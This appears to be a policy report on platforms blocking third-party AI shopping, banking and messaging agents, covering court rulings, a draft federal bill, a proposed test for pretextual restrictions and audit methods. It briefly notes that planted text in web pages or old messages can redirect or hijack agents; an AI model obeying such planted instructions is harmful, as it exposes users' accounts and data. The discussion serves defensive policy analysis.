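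The August ruling worsens the incentives, because an agent that works through the user's browser and hides its identity is hard to block and now probably outside the CFAA too. More makers will probably hide their agents' identity unless they gain something by disclosing it.

A user-agent string is also weak evidence, because any program can send any name. A site can be more confident if the agent's maker signs each request with a secret key and the site checks the signature against the matching public key. The signature proves who made the agent but not what the customer has allowed it to do. To establish that, the site needs a record of her permission that states its limits and that she can cancel.

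### JPMorgan and shared passwords

JPMorgan Chase took a middle position in October 2026. It objected to customers sharing their passwords with AI agents, but it allows read-only access to accounts through intermediaries, companies that connect bank accounts to outside apps. A customer can choose to let an app see her balance, but the bank decides how the app gets it. She doesn't have to share a password that would also let the agent move her money.

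This is a much better fit than a general ban, because it removes the danger the bank complained about and keeps much of the benefit. An agent can still warn her that a bill is due or that a subscription's price has gone up.

The password objection doesn't explain why access should be read-only. A separate key could just as easily allow an agent to pay the customer's usual electricity company up to $200 a month. The bank needs another reason to forbid that, and it probably has one, since a mistaken transfer can be hard to recover and the bank may have to refund the customer. That reason is convincing for payments to strangers but much less so for a regular bill with a monthly cap.

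Intermediaries need watching too. If the bank approves only a few of them, or if they charge agents high fees, a small agent maker could be shut out even though the bank never refused it.

### The AI AGENT Act draft

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft of a federal law on agents' access in June 2026. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would let anyone who uses a large online platform appoint an agent to act there on the same terms as the user, with no more access than the user has. The duty to allow this would apply to platforms with over 50 million American customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year, including shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services. It would almost certainly cover Amazon, but not a restaurant's booking page.

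An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before using a platform's interface. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent could work in the meantime. If it couldn't, a start-up might wait six months to launch. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that any single platform or agent provider owned or supplied with most of its revenue. This safeguard is useful, but a certifier that earned 40% of its revenue from Google would still pass.

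Under duties of loyalty and care, an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, depart from her instructions or reasonable expectations, or act in a way that would foreseeably harm her. It would have to show ordinary care, protect her data and keep records she could see. It could use her data only to provide the service, never for advertising. No contract or consent screen could remove these duties. They would matter a great deal to Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising. Muse could not use what it learned about a customer's shopping to choose the ads she sees on Instagram. It would also break the duty of loyalty if it recommended a worse kettle because Amazon had paid it to.

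A platform would have to provide an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could set usage limits and charge fees in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. It could also set privacy and security standards that were reasonably necessary to address a threat, but would have to file them with the FTC, which would publish them. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to report its reason to the FTC and tell the provider what was wrong. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, a figure still in brackets, and could appeal.

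Under the draft, a platform that connects its own agent to its service would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface. The FTC could also set special terms for platforms' own agents. The wording needs work, because the duty depends on a platform offering a "custodial user service", which the draft never defines. Amazon could argue that Rufus is a feature of its shop and not such a service.

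The filing duties would help most in telling safety from pretext. Amazon would have had to publish its security standard before it refused Muse and then state which part Muse failed. This would make it easy to see if Amazon later changed its reason or if its own agent did not meet the standard. The appeal would help less because the FTC could overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. A platform with a plausible report would often win, and the agent would stay blocked during the appeal.

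The draft also doesn't settle what counts as a cost. An agent that ignores sponsored products may cost Amazon advertising revenue, but the limit on fees seems to let Amazon recover only the cost of providing access. If so, Amazon would have to make up the lost revenue some other way, perhaps by charging sellers more. Customers who do their own shopping might then pay part of that increase through higher prices.

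The draft also treats a person who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so someone using OpenClaw at home would apparently have to register with the FTC and keep real-time records of what the agent did. Exempting personal use would fix this, and the platform could still stop an agent that repeatedly helped with fraud.

### Is a right to use agents premature?

Warner's draft would write into law a version of Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas's proposal that people should have a right to use an agent that meets four conditions. Neither Comet nor Muse clearly meets all four.

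| Fradkin and Imas's condition | Comet's Assistant | Muse | Warner's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in as the user, from her own browser | Yes | No, it runs in Meta's cloud | Not required, since the platform provides an interface |
| Does only what the user has asked | Yes by design, though planted text could redirect it | Buys only when authorised, according to Meta | Required |
| Declares that it is an agent and whom it serves | No | No, according to Amazon | Required through registration and checks on each request |
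| Collects no more data than it needs | Disputed | Disputed | Required, with no use for advertising |

The first condition matches the Ninth Circuit's distinction, but it is a poor guide to safety. Comet met the condition, and its flaws still exposed every account the user had open. Warner's draft is better on this point because it depends on what the agent may do rather than where the agent runs.

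Rinehart replied that a mandate would override private contracts before standards had settled. Events since his February essay partly support him. Meta has signed up several large retailers, Robinhood has opened its accounts to outside agents, and Amazon and Meta are negotiating. The draft's timetable also supports him. The FTC would have a year to write the detailed rules, but the law would take effect after a year even if the FTC hadn't finished. In that case, platforms and agent makers would have to follow broad duties without knowing what those duties required.

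But the deals have mostly gone to companies with something to offer in return, such as Meta, which can bring a retailer a huge number of customers. Perplexity was sued. The customer has no part in these negotiations, so the resulting contracts don't show what she would have allowed. She might prefer an agent that ignores advertising to one whose maker has agreed to show it.

Rinehart's other objection is that many copies of an agent could overwhelm a site built for people. This matters less under Warner's draft, which allows limits and fees for heavy use. The draft's duty of loyalty also partly addresses his point that human travel agents owe their clients duties that software does not.

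How much the user's permission should count depends on who bears the harm. A customer who lets an agent buy her a kettle mostly risks her own money, so her decision should usually prevail over the shop's. But she can't accept a risk on behalf of a bank that may have to refund her, or of friends whose messages the agent can read. Warner's draft partly reflects this by excluding other users' content from its definition of a user's social media data.

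Congress could adopt the draft in stages. It could start by requiring the largest platforms to publish their security standards and report each refusal, without yet requiring them to admit any agents. Amazon would then have to put its reason for blocking Muse on record, with little risk to its security. A right of access could follow for reading and small purchases, once platforms can reliably check an agent's identity and the user's permission. That right should extend to transfers of savings last, if at all.

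## Testing a restriction for pretext

Courts and regulators asked similar questions in the disputes over Comcast, Kodak, Hilti, WhatsApp and Android, although they applied different laws. The eight questions below combine these into a single test. The test is original to this report, and no court or agency uses it. The ratings of the evidence are judgements based on how those disputes went.

The questions first cover the danger, then how the rule compares with it, and finally how the platform applies the rule. The word in brackets shows which side the evidence favours.

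| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the risk documented? | The platform can't name a specific risk, or its own records show no sign of one (pretext) | It quotes general research on attacks against agents (genuine) |
| 2. Did the evidence come before the rule? | Engineers wrote warnings or incident reports before the rule (genuine) | A small company that rarely writes things down has no early records (pretext) |
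| 3. Does the rule fit the risk? | It leaves alone equally dangerous conduct that earns the platform money (pretext) | It also catches some harmless conduct (pretext) |
| 4. Does it bind the owner's product where the risk is equal? | It exempts the owner's product, and measurements show the same risk (pretext) | It binds the owner's product, but hardly anyone uses that product (genuine) |
| 5. Was a narrower measure available? | The platform rejected one that had worked in its own tests (pretext) | An outsider can imagine one (pretext) |
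| 6. Does the platform disclose the rule? | It blocks in secret and tells users that the rival's agent is faulty (pretext) | It keeps its detection methods private (pretext) |
| 7. Can the agent's maker appeal? | The maker fixed the stated fault, and the platform kept the block without giving a new reason (pretext) | The platform has no appeals process (pretext) |
| 8. Does the rule expire? | The platform removed the danger in another way but kept the rule (pretext) | The rule has no end date (pretext) |

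The answers should not be added up. A platform that discovers an agent under attack may have to block it within the hour, with a crude rule and no appeal. That should not count against the platform in the first week, but the platform should explain the rule if it is still in place a year later.

Disclosure, appeal and expiry usually reveal little about motive, because many honest companies neglect them. They are still worth demanding because they let outsiders find and correct a bad rule, whatever the reason for it. The platform's best defence is early evidence of a risk. A researcher's demonstration of an attack is enough, because it gives the platform a good reason to act before anyone gets hurt.

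### A case that turned on most of these questions

The Toronto Real Estate Board kept sale prices and some other data out of the feed it supplied to brokers who ran websites. It said it was protecting the privacy of buyers and sellers. Canada's Competition Tribunal found that the board mainly wanted to shield its members from internet brokerages, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2017) upheld that finding.

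The timing of the privacy reason counted against the board. During the policy's development, privacy appeared in the minutes of only two meetings, both in May 2011. The board had a chief privacy officer, but there was no evidence from that officer that privacy law required the policy. The Tribunal called the privacy concerns "an afterthought" and a pretext.

The rule was also poorly suited to the reason given for it. Every member could see the withheld data, and the board's own system let members email up to 100 sold listings at a time to anyone. Two brokers displayed the data online, apparently in breach of the policy, and the board did nothing for many months. Few clients had complained about their data appearing online.

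The board argued that publishing data on the internet is different in kind from sending it by email or fax. The argument has some force, because a website can show every sale to everyone, while an email reaches one client. But it is much less persuasive because the board did not make it while writing the rule.

The court corrected the Tribunal, holding that if a law requires a policy, the company's motive for adopting it is irrelevant. The company still has to prove that the law requires that particular policy, which the Toronto board failed to do. A bank with a legal duty to block agents therefore doesn't need to show that it had that duty in mind when it blocked them, but a general mention of "regulation" is not enough.

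### A matched audit

Outsiders can't read a company's minutes until someone forces it to disclose them, but they can count how often its platform refuses an agent. For example, a tester might send two agents to do everyday jobs on a platform and find that it blocks a rival's agent in 58% of trials and the owner's agent in 22%. Differences between the agents' jobs may explain the whole 36-point gap, even though it looks like favouritism.

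Say the platform blocks 10% of low-risk tasks, such as checking an order, and 70% of high-risk tasks, such as changing a delivery address, whichever agent attempts them. High-risk tasks make up 80% of the rival's trials and 20% of the owner's:

- **Rival's agent:** 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%
- **Owner's agent:** 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

The platform treats the two agents identically, and the whole gap comes from the mix of tasks. But different block rates can produce the same totals.

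| | Low-risk tasks blocked | High-risk tasks blocked | High-risk share of trials | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, rival | 10% | 70% | 80% | 58% |
| Equal treatment, owner | 10% | 70% | 20% | 22% |
| Unequal treatment, rival | 30% | 65% | 80% | 58% |
| Unequal treatment, owner | 15% | 50% | 20% | 22% |

With unequal treatment, the platform blocks the rival 15 percentage points more often at both risk levels. If it applied the owner's block rates to the rival's tasks, it would block 43% of them. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for 21 points of the gap (43 minus 22), and unequal treatment accounts for the other 15.

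A matched audit removes the effect of task mix by giving both agents the same tasks, at the same times, from similar accounts. If half the tasks are high-risk, the block rate is 40% for both agents under equal treatment, but 47.5% for the rival's agent and 32.5% for the owner's under unequal treatment.

The tester needs enough trials to rule out chance. With 25 independent low-risk trials per agent, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 trials each, the margin falls to about 11 points and the gap is probably real.

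A gap in treatment that remains after matching doesn't prove pretext, since the rival's agent may be easier to hijack. The tester should compare agents with similar scores on the same attack test. If the platform still treats them differently, it has to explain why.

### Who decides which tasks are risky?

The conclusion that the mix of tasks explains everything depends on the risk labels, which the platform may have assigned. Suppose the platform labels a task high-risk whenever an agent performs it by operating the on-screen interface, and reserves the safer, structured route for its own agent. The rival's tasks will then mostly count as high-risk. An auditor who compares only tasks with the same label will find no discrimination, even though the restriction put the rival's tasks in the high-risk category.

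Statisticians call this included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with an American employer that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black workers. Comparing only workers with diplomas would have made the requirement look harmless. The Supreme Court ruled the requirement illegal in 1971, finding that it had little to do with job performance.

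Leaving out a factor that matters causes the opposite error, omitted-variable bias, which makes a fair platform look unfair. Jung and colleagues propose using all the available information to estimate how likely each case is to end badly, then comparing cases with similar estimates. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The difference was larger than a standard analysis had suggested.

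For agents, the estimate would be the chance that a task leads to a loss, such as a refund or a stolen account. The platform can calculate this only for tasks it has allowed, because it can't observe whether a blocked task would have gone wrong. A platform that has blocked every outside agent from the start therefore has no loss figures of its own to prove that they are riskier.

### What published audits have found

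*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) describes a matched test of American housing from the early 1970s, in which 80% of white couples were told that a flat was available, compared with fewer than half of minority couples. The Wehe app used the same method to test mobile carriers.

The closest equivalent for AI agents is in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026). The researchers visited 4,705 popular websites with the same software from the same network, changing only the name the software gave. Sites refused it 21.2% of the time when it identified itself as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page-fetching agent uses, 5.7% when it identified itself as an unknown research bot, and 0.5% when it identified itself as the Firefox browser.

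Web pages also change by themselves, because advertisements rotate and some visits fail. To measure this, Chen and colleagues visited each page three times as Chrome and treated one of those visits as if it came from an agent. A simple comparison would have wrongly reported different treatment on 7.2% of sites. Their stricter thresholds cut that to 0.9%. When they revisited every flagged page four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names happened again.

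Most of the sites that refused seem to have been turning away impostors rather than AI. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real page-fetching tool, which connects from addresses the company publishes, to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The real tool retrieved 77% of them. Sites also refused the imitation software about as often when it falsely claimed to be Google's search crawler. An auditor who relied only on the 21% figure would have accused many sites unfairly.

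This doesn't clear all the sites. Sites behind Cloudflare, a large delivery network, refused the unknown bot 0.9% of the time and ChatGPT-User 27% of the time, so somebody had evidently written a rule for AI names. When page-fetching agents were refused, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt files did not forbid those agents. A check that depends on published addresses also favours large companies, because an individual running an open-source agent at home has none to publish.

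Chen and colleagues never logged in, so their results cover reading pages, not shopping or banking. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent an openly identified bot and an openly identified automated browser to 555 merchant sites. Neither could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%), and the share was 43% among the 35 travel sites. If their own tools caused a failure, they marked the site as not assessed. Every audit needs this rule, since an agent that crashes on a train company's booking form looks much like one that the company has blocked.

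An audit can also largely clear a platform that many shoppers suspect. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, surveyed 300 British online shoppers, and 78% thought Amazon's search results favoured products that Amazon sold itself. They also analysed over a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites. After allowing for price, quality, past sales and delivery, they found an advantage for Amazon, of 4.9%, in only one of eight samples of identical products. Amazon's own-brand goods were 46% to 50% less visible than comparable products from other sellers.

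Some of those adjustments could hide favouritism, however, because past sales depend partly on earlier rankings and fast delivery often means Amazon's own Prime service. Jürgensmeier and Skiera reduced this problem by taking their legitimate factors from what Amazon discloses under EU law and from what shoppers said they cared about. An auditor of agent rules should likewise decide what counts as risk before looking at the results, so that neither side can choose the definition that suits it.

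Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that researchers who repeated earlier tests of TikTok's recommendations after three years found that the system had changed significantly. The work took about nine person-months. Agents and the rules against them change much faster than that, so a simple test repeated every month is more useful than an elaborate one done once.

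### Combining the clues

An investigation usually produces conflicting clues, which can be combined using Bayes' rule. The investigator starts with the odds of pretext before any evidence and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is how many times more common the clue is among pretextual restrictions than among genuine ones. A ratio above 1 favours pretext, and a ratio below 1 favours a genuine reason.

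Take a restriction with even starting odds and three clues:

- The rule exempts the owner's product, with a ratio of 3.
- The platform refused to try a milder measure, with a ratio of 2.
- Incident reports existed before the rule, with a ratio of 1/2.

The odds become 1 × 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3, or three to one, which is a probability of 75%.

These ratios are illustrations, because nobody has a collection of restrictions with undisputed motives from which to measure them. The starting odds matter just as much. An investigator who thinks that one restriction in five is a pretext starts at odds of 1 to 4, and the same clues raise those odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

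Multiplying also assumes that the clues are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there are 100 pretextual restrictions and 100 genuine ones. The exemption appears in 60 of the pretextual cases and 20 of the genuine ones, a ratio of 3. The refusal to try a milder measure appears in 50 and 25, a ratio of 2. If the clues were independent, both would appear in 30 pretextual cases and 5 genuine ones, a ratio of 6.

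But a company that exempts its own product has less reason to work on a milder rule, because the ban doesn't affect its own users. The two clues will therefore tend to appear together whatever the motive. Suppose both appear in 45 pretextual cases and 15 genuine ones. The combined ratio is then only 3, so the refusal adds no evidence once the exemption is known. With the incident reports included, the odds are 1.5 and the probability is 60%, well below 75%.

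Forensic scientists have the same problem. *Honey authenticity*, on how laboratories should report tests of suspect honey, describes a cautious solution, which is to count only one of two strongly correlated results. The same approach makes sense when testing for pretext. A platform's press statement, help page and lawyer's letter may all give the same shifting reason, but they probably come from one decision and should count as one piece of evidence.

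A deeper weakness of the calculation is that it allows only two possibilities, while many restrictions have mixed motives. It works better if the two possibilities are that the platform would have imposed the same rule on a non-competitor and that it would not.

### Calling: a bank that blocks every agent, including its own

The first of three invented cases resembles real events. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, and that Bank of America is limiting agents until it works out who is liable for payments they authorise. Several of Canada's largest banks have similar bans, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). The invented bank goes further and also stops its own assistant from moving money.

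The restriction passes the equal-treatment question, but this is weaker evidence that the restriction is genuine than it seems. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. A customer with $20,000 in an account paying 0.4% would earn $720 more a year at 4%. The bank loses little by restricting its own assistant, which presumably was never going to move that customer's savings to a competitor.

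Comparing the payments a bank lets AI agents make with those it blocks can show whether it is guarding against theft or protecting its deposits. A hijacked agent could send money to a thief, and the bank might never recover it. A transfer to the customer's own account at another bank is much less useful to a thief, but it reduces the first bank's deposits. If the bank lets agents pay strangers but not make these transfers, it is almost certainly protecting its deposits. If it bans both, preventing theft explains the ban about as well as protecting deposits does.

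On these facts the ban is probably genuine, though it is convenient for the bank. The most useful demand is for an end point to it. Bank of America has tied its own limit to new liability rules, but not to a date. The bank in this example could start by allowing transfers between a customer's own accounts, with a one-day delay and a notice to her phone.

### Remembering: a service that lets only its own agent read stored messages

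A messaging service lets its own assistant search a user's old messages, so it can find the address her sister sent in March. The service refuses other companies' assistants the same access, to protect the privacy of the people who wrote to her.

Privacy is easy to misuse as a reason for a restriction. In *Privacy Pretexts*, Van Loo (2022) accuses technology companies including Amazon, Meta and Alphabet of citing privacy to keep information from competitors. Here, though, the privacy concern has substance, because the user can't consent for her sister.

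But the sister hasn't agreed to the service's own assistant either, so the service needs to show that an outside assistant would expose her more. It can do so if it already stores the messages, because an outside company would put a second copy on its own servers, where the service couldn't delete it. The argument is much weaker if the messages are encrypted so that the service itself can't read them, since its own assistant then creates a new exposure too. Planted instructions in an old message could mislead either assistant.

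A narrower measure than a ban would let the outside assistant search for messages, receive only the matches, process them on the user's phone, and keep nothing. If the assistant's maker agrees to this and the assistant resists hijacking as well as the service's own does, there is no second copy of the messages and the reason for the ban no longer applies. Refusing access then would be strong evidence that the service is protecting its own assistant from competition.

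If the service also lets users export whole conversations to a file they can send anywhere, it already accepts more exposure than a search would cause. The service could answer that people rarely export their messages, while an assistant would search them every day. That would justify a daily limit on searches, but not a total refusal. If the service doesn't offer such a limit, the restriction seems to reflect a real concern for privacy but to exclude more than that concern requires.

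### Scheduling: a battery limit that exempts the owner

A phone maker lets each outside agent use 1% of a full charge for background tasks overnight. Its own assistant has no limit. The company says background tasks drain batteries, which is true, and users do blame the phone for the drain.

This is the easiest case to test, because both products use the same resource and anyone with the right equipment can measure it. Suppose a fare check uses 0.2% of a battery charge for an outside agent and 0.15% for the phone maker's assistant, which runs when the system is already awake. To protect batteries, the company limits the outside agent to five checks a night, or 1% of a charge. Its own assistant makes 20 checks and uses 3%.

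The phone maker's assistant is more efficient, and the company should keep that advantage. A 3% limit for everyone would preserve it, allowing the outside agent 15 checks and the company's assistant 20. If the efficiency comes from a shared wake-up schedule that outside agents can't join, the company would have to justify that too. Security updates can reasonably run outside any limit, since a phone without them is in danger, but the exemption shouldn't extend to everything else the company makes.

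If the phone maker refuses a common limit after seeing these measurements, battery life can't be its real reason for the exemption. The exemption may still have an innocent explanation, for example that the engineers who wrote the limit never thought of the assistant as an app. That would be believable if the company fixed the rule soon after someone pointed out the oversight.

### What users can see and regulators can demand

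A user sees the outside of a restriction, while a regulator with legal powers can see how it came about.

| Question | What a user can see | What a regulator can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The reason in the terms or the error message | Incident records and losses, including those from the owner's product |
| Timing | The dates of the rule and of the public reason | Minutes, engineers' reports and earlier drafts |
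| Fit | Which tasks fail | Logs of every block, by task and by maker |
| Equal treatment | Whether the owner's assistant can do the same task | The owner's permissions, traffic and attack tests |
| Narrower measures | What competing platforms allow | Tests of milder rules, and offers the platform turned down |
| Disclosure | What the platform says after a block | Instructions to customer service staff |
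| Appeal | Whether there is anywhere to complain | The results of appeals, by maker |
| Expiry | An end date or condition | Reviews of the rule since it began |

A regulator should start with the records from before the rule, because they are easy for the platform to find and the hardest to invent afterwards. It should also check what the platform withholds. In the dispute over Apple's warning screens and its fees on outside payments, the trial judge found that Apple had wrongly withheld ordinary business documents as confidential legal advice. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that some of those documents were instrumental in her findings. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, they showed that Apple had worked out how much friction would make developers give up on outside links. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but reversed part of the order.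 In May 2026, Apple asked the Supreme Court to review the legal standard for contempt.

If the outside agents a platform admits cause fewer losses than its own agent, the platform may be holding outsiders to a higher standard, but a fair rule can produce the same figures. Jung and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. If the qualified applicants in one group all have a 95% chance and those in another all have a 99% chance, the groups' repayment rates will differ even though the bank applied the same rule to both. A regulator should therefore look at agents close to the cut-off, where a double standard would show.

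The best evidence would come from an experiment inside the platform. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that randomised experiments run by platforms identify effects most reliably, but are rare because platforms decide whether to run them. A regulator with the power to order one could do so. The platform would lift the restriction for a random 5% of users who volunteer, cap each payment at a small sum, and compare the two groups' losses after three months. The experiment would also supply the missing information about tasks the platform has always blocked. It would suit table bookings and small purchases, but not transfers of savings.

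Regulators should also protect outside testers. Researchers often use fake accounts to test platforms, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes how they hide that the accounts are fake so that the platform treats them normally. Testers who risk prosecution will probably test something else. A regulator could register testers in advance and require them to use their own money, leave other customers alone and report what they find to the platform first.

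A user can do a small version of the matched audit in ten minutes. She can repeat the failed task by hand, with the platform's own assistant, and with a second outside agent, noting the date and exact error message each time. If the task fails by hand, the site is probably broken. If only one outside agent fails, that agent may be faulty or specifically blocked. If every outside agent fails and the platform's assistant succeeds, she can reasonably ask the platform which risk the rule addresses and what an outside agent would have to change.

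She shouldn't disguise the agent to see whether it gets through. She could lose her account, and the platform could then say it blocked her for the disguise. One person's results can't show a pattern, because sites fail for many reasons. A consumer group that collects a few hundred reports like hers, with dates and tasks, can compare them and give a regulator grounds to ask for the logs.
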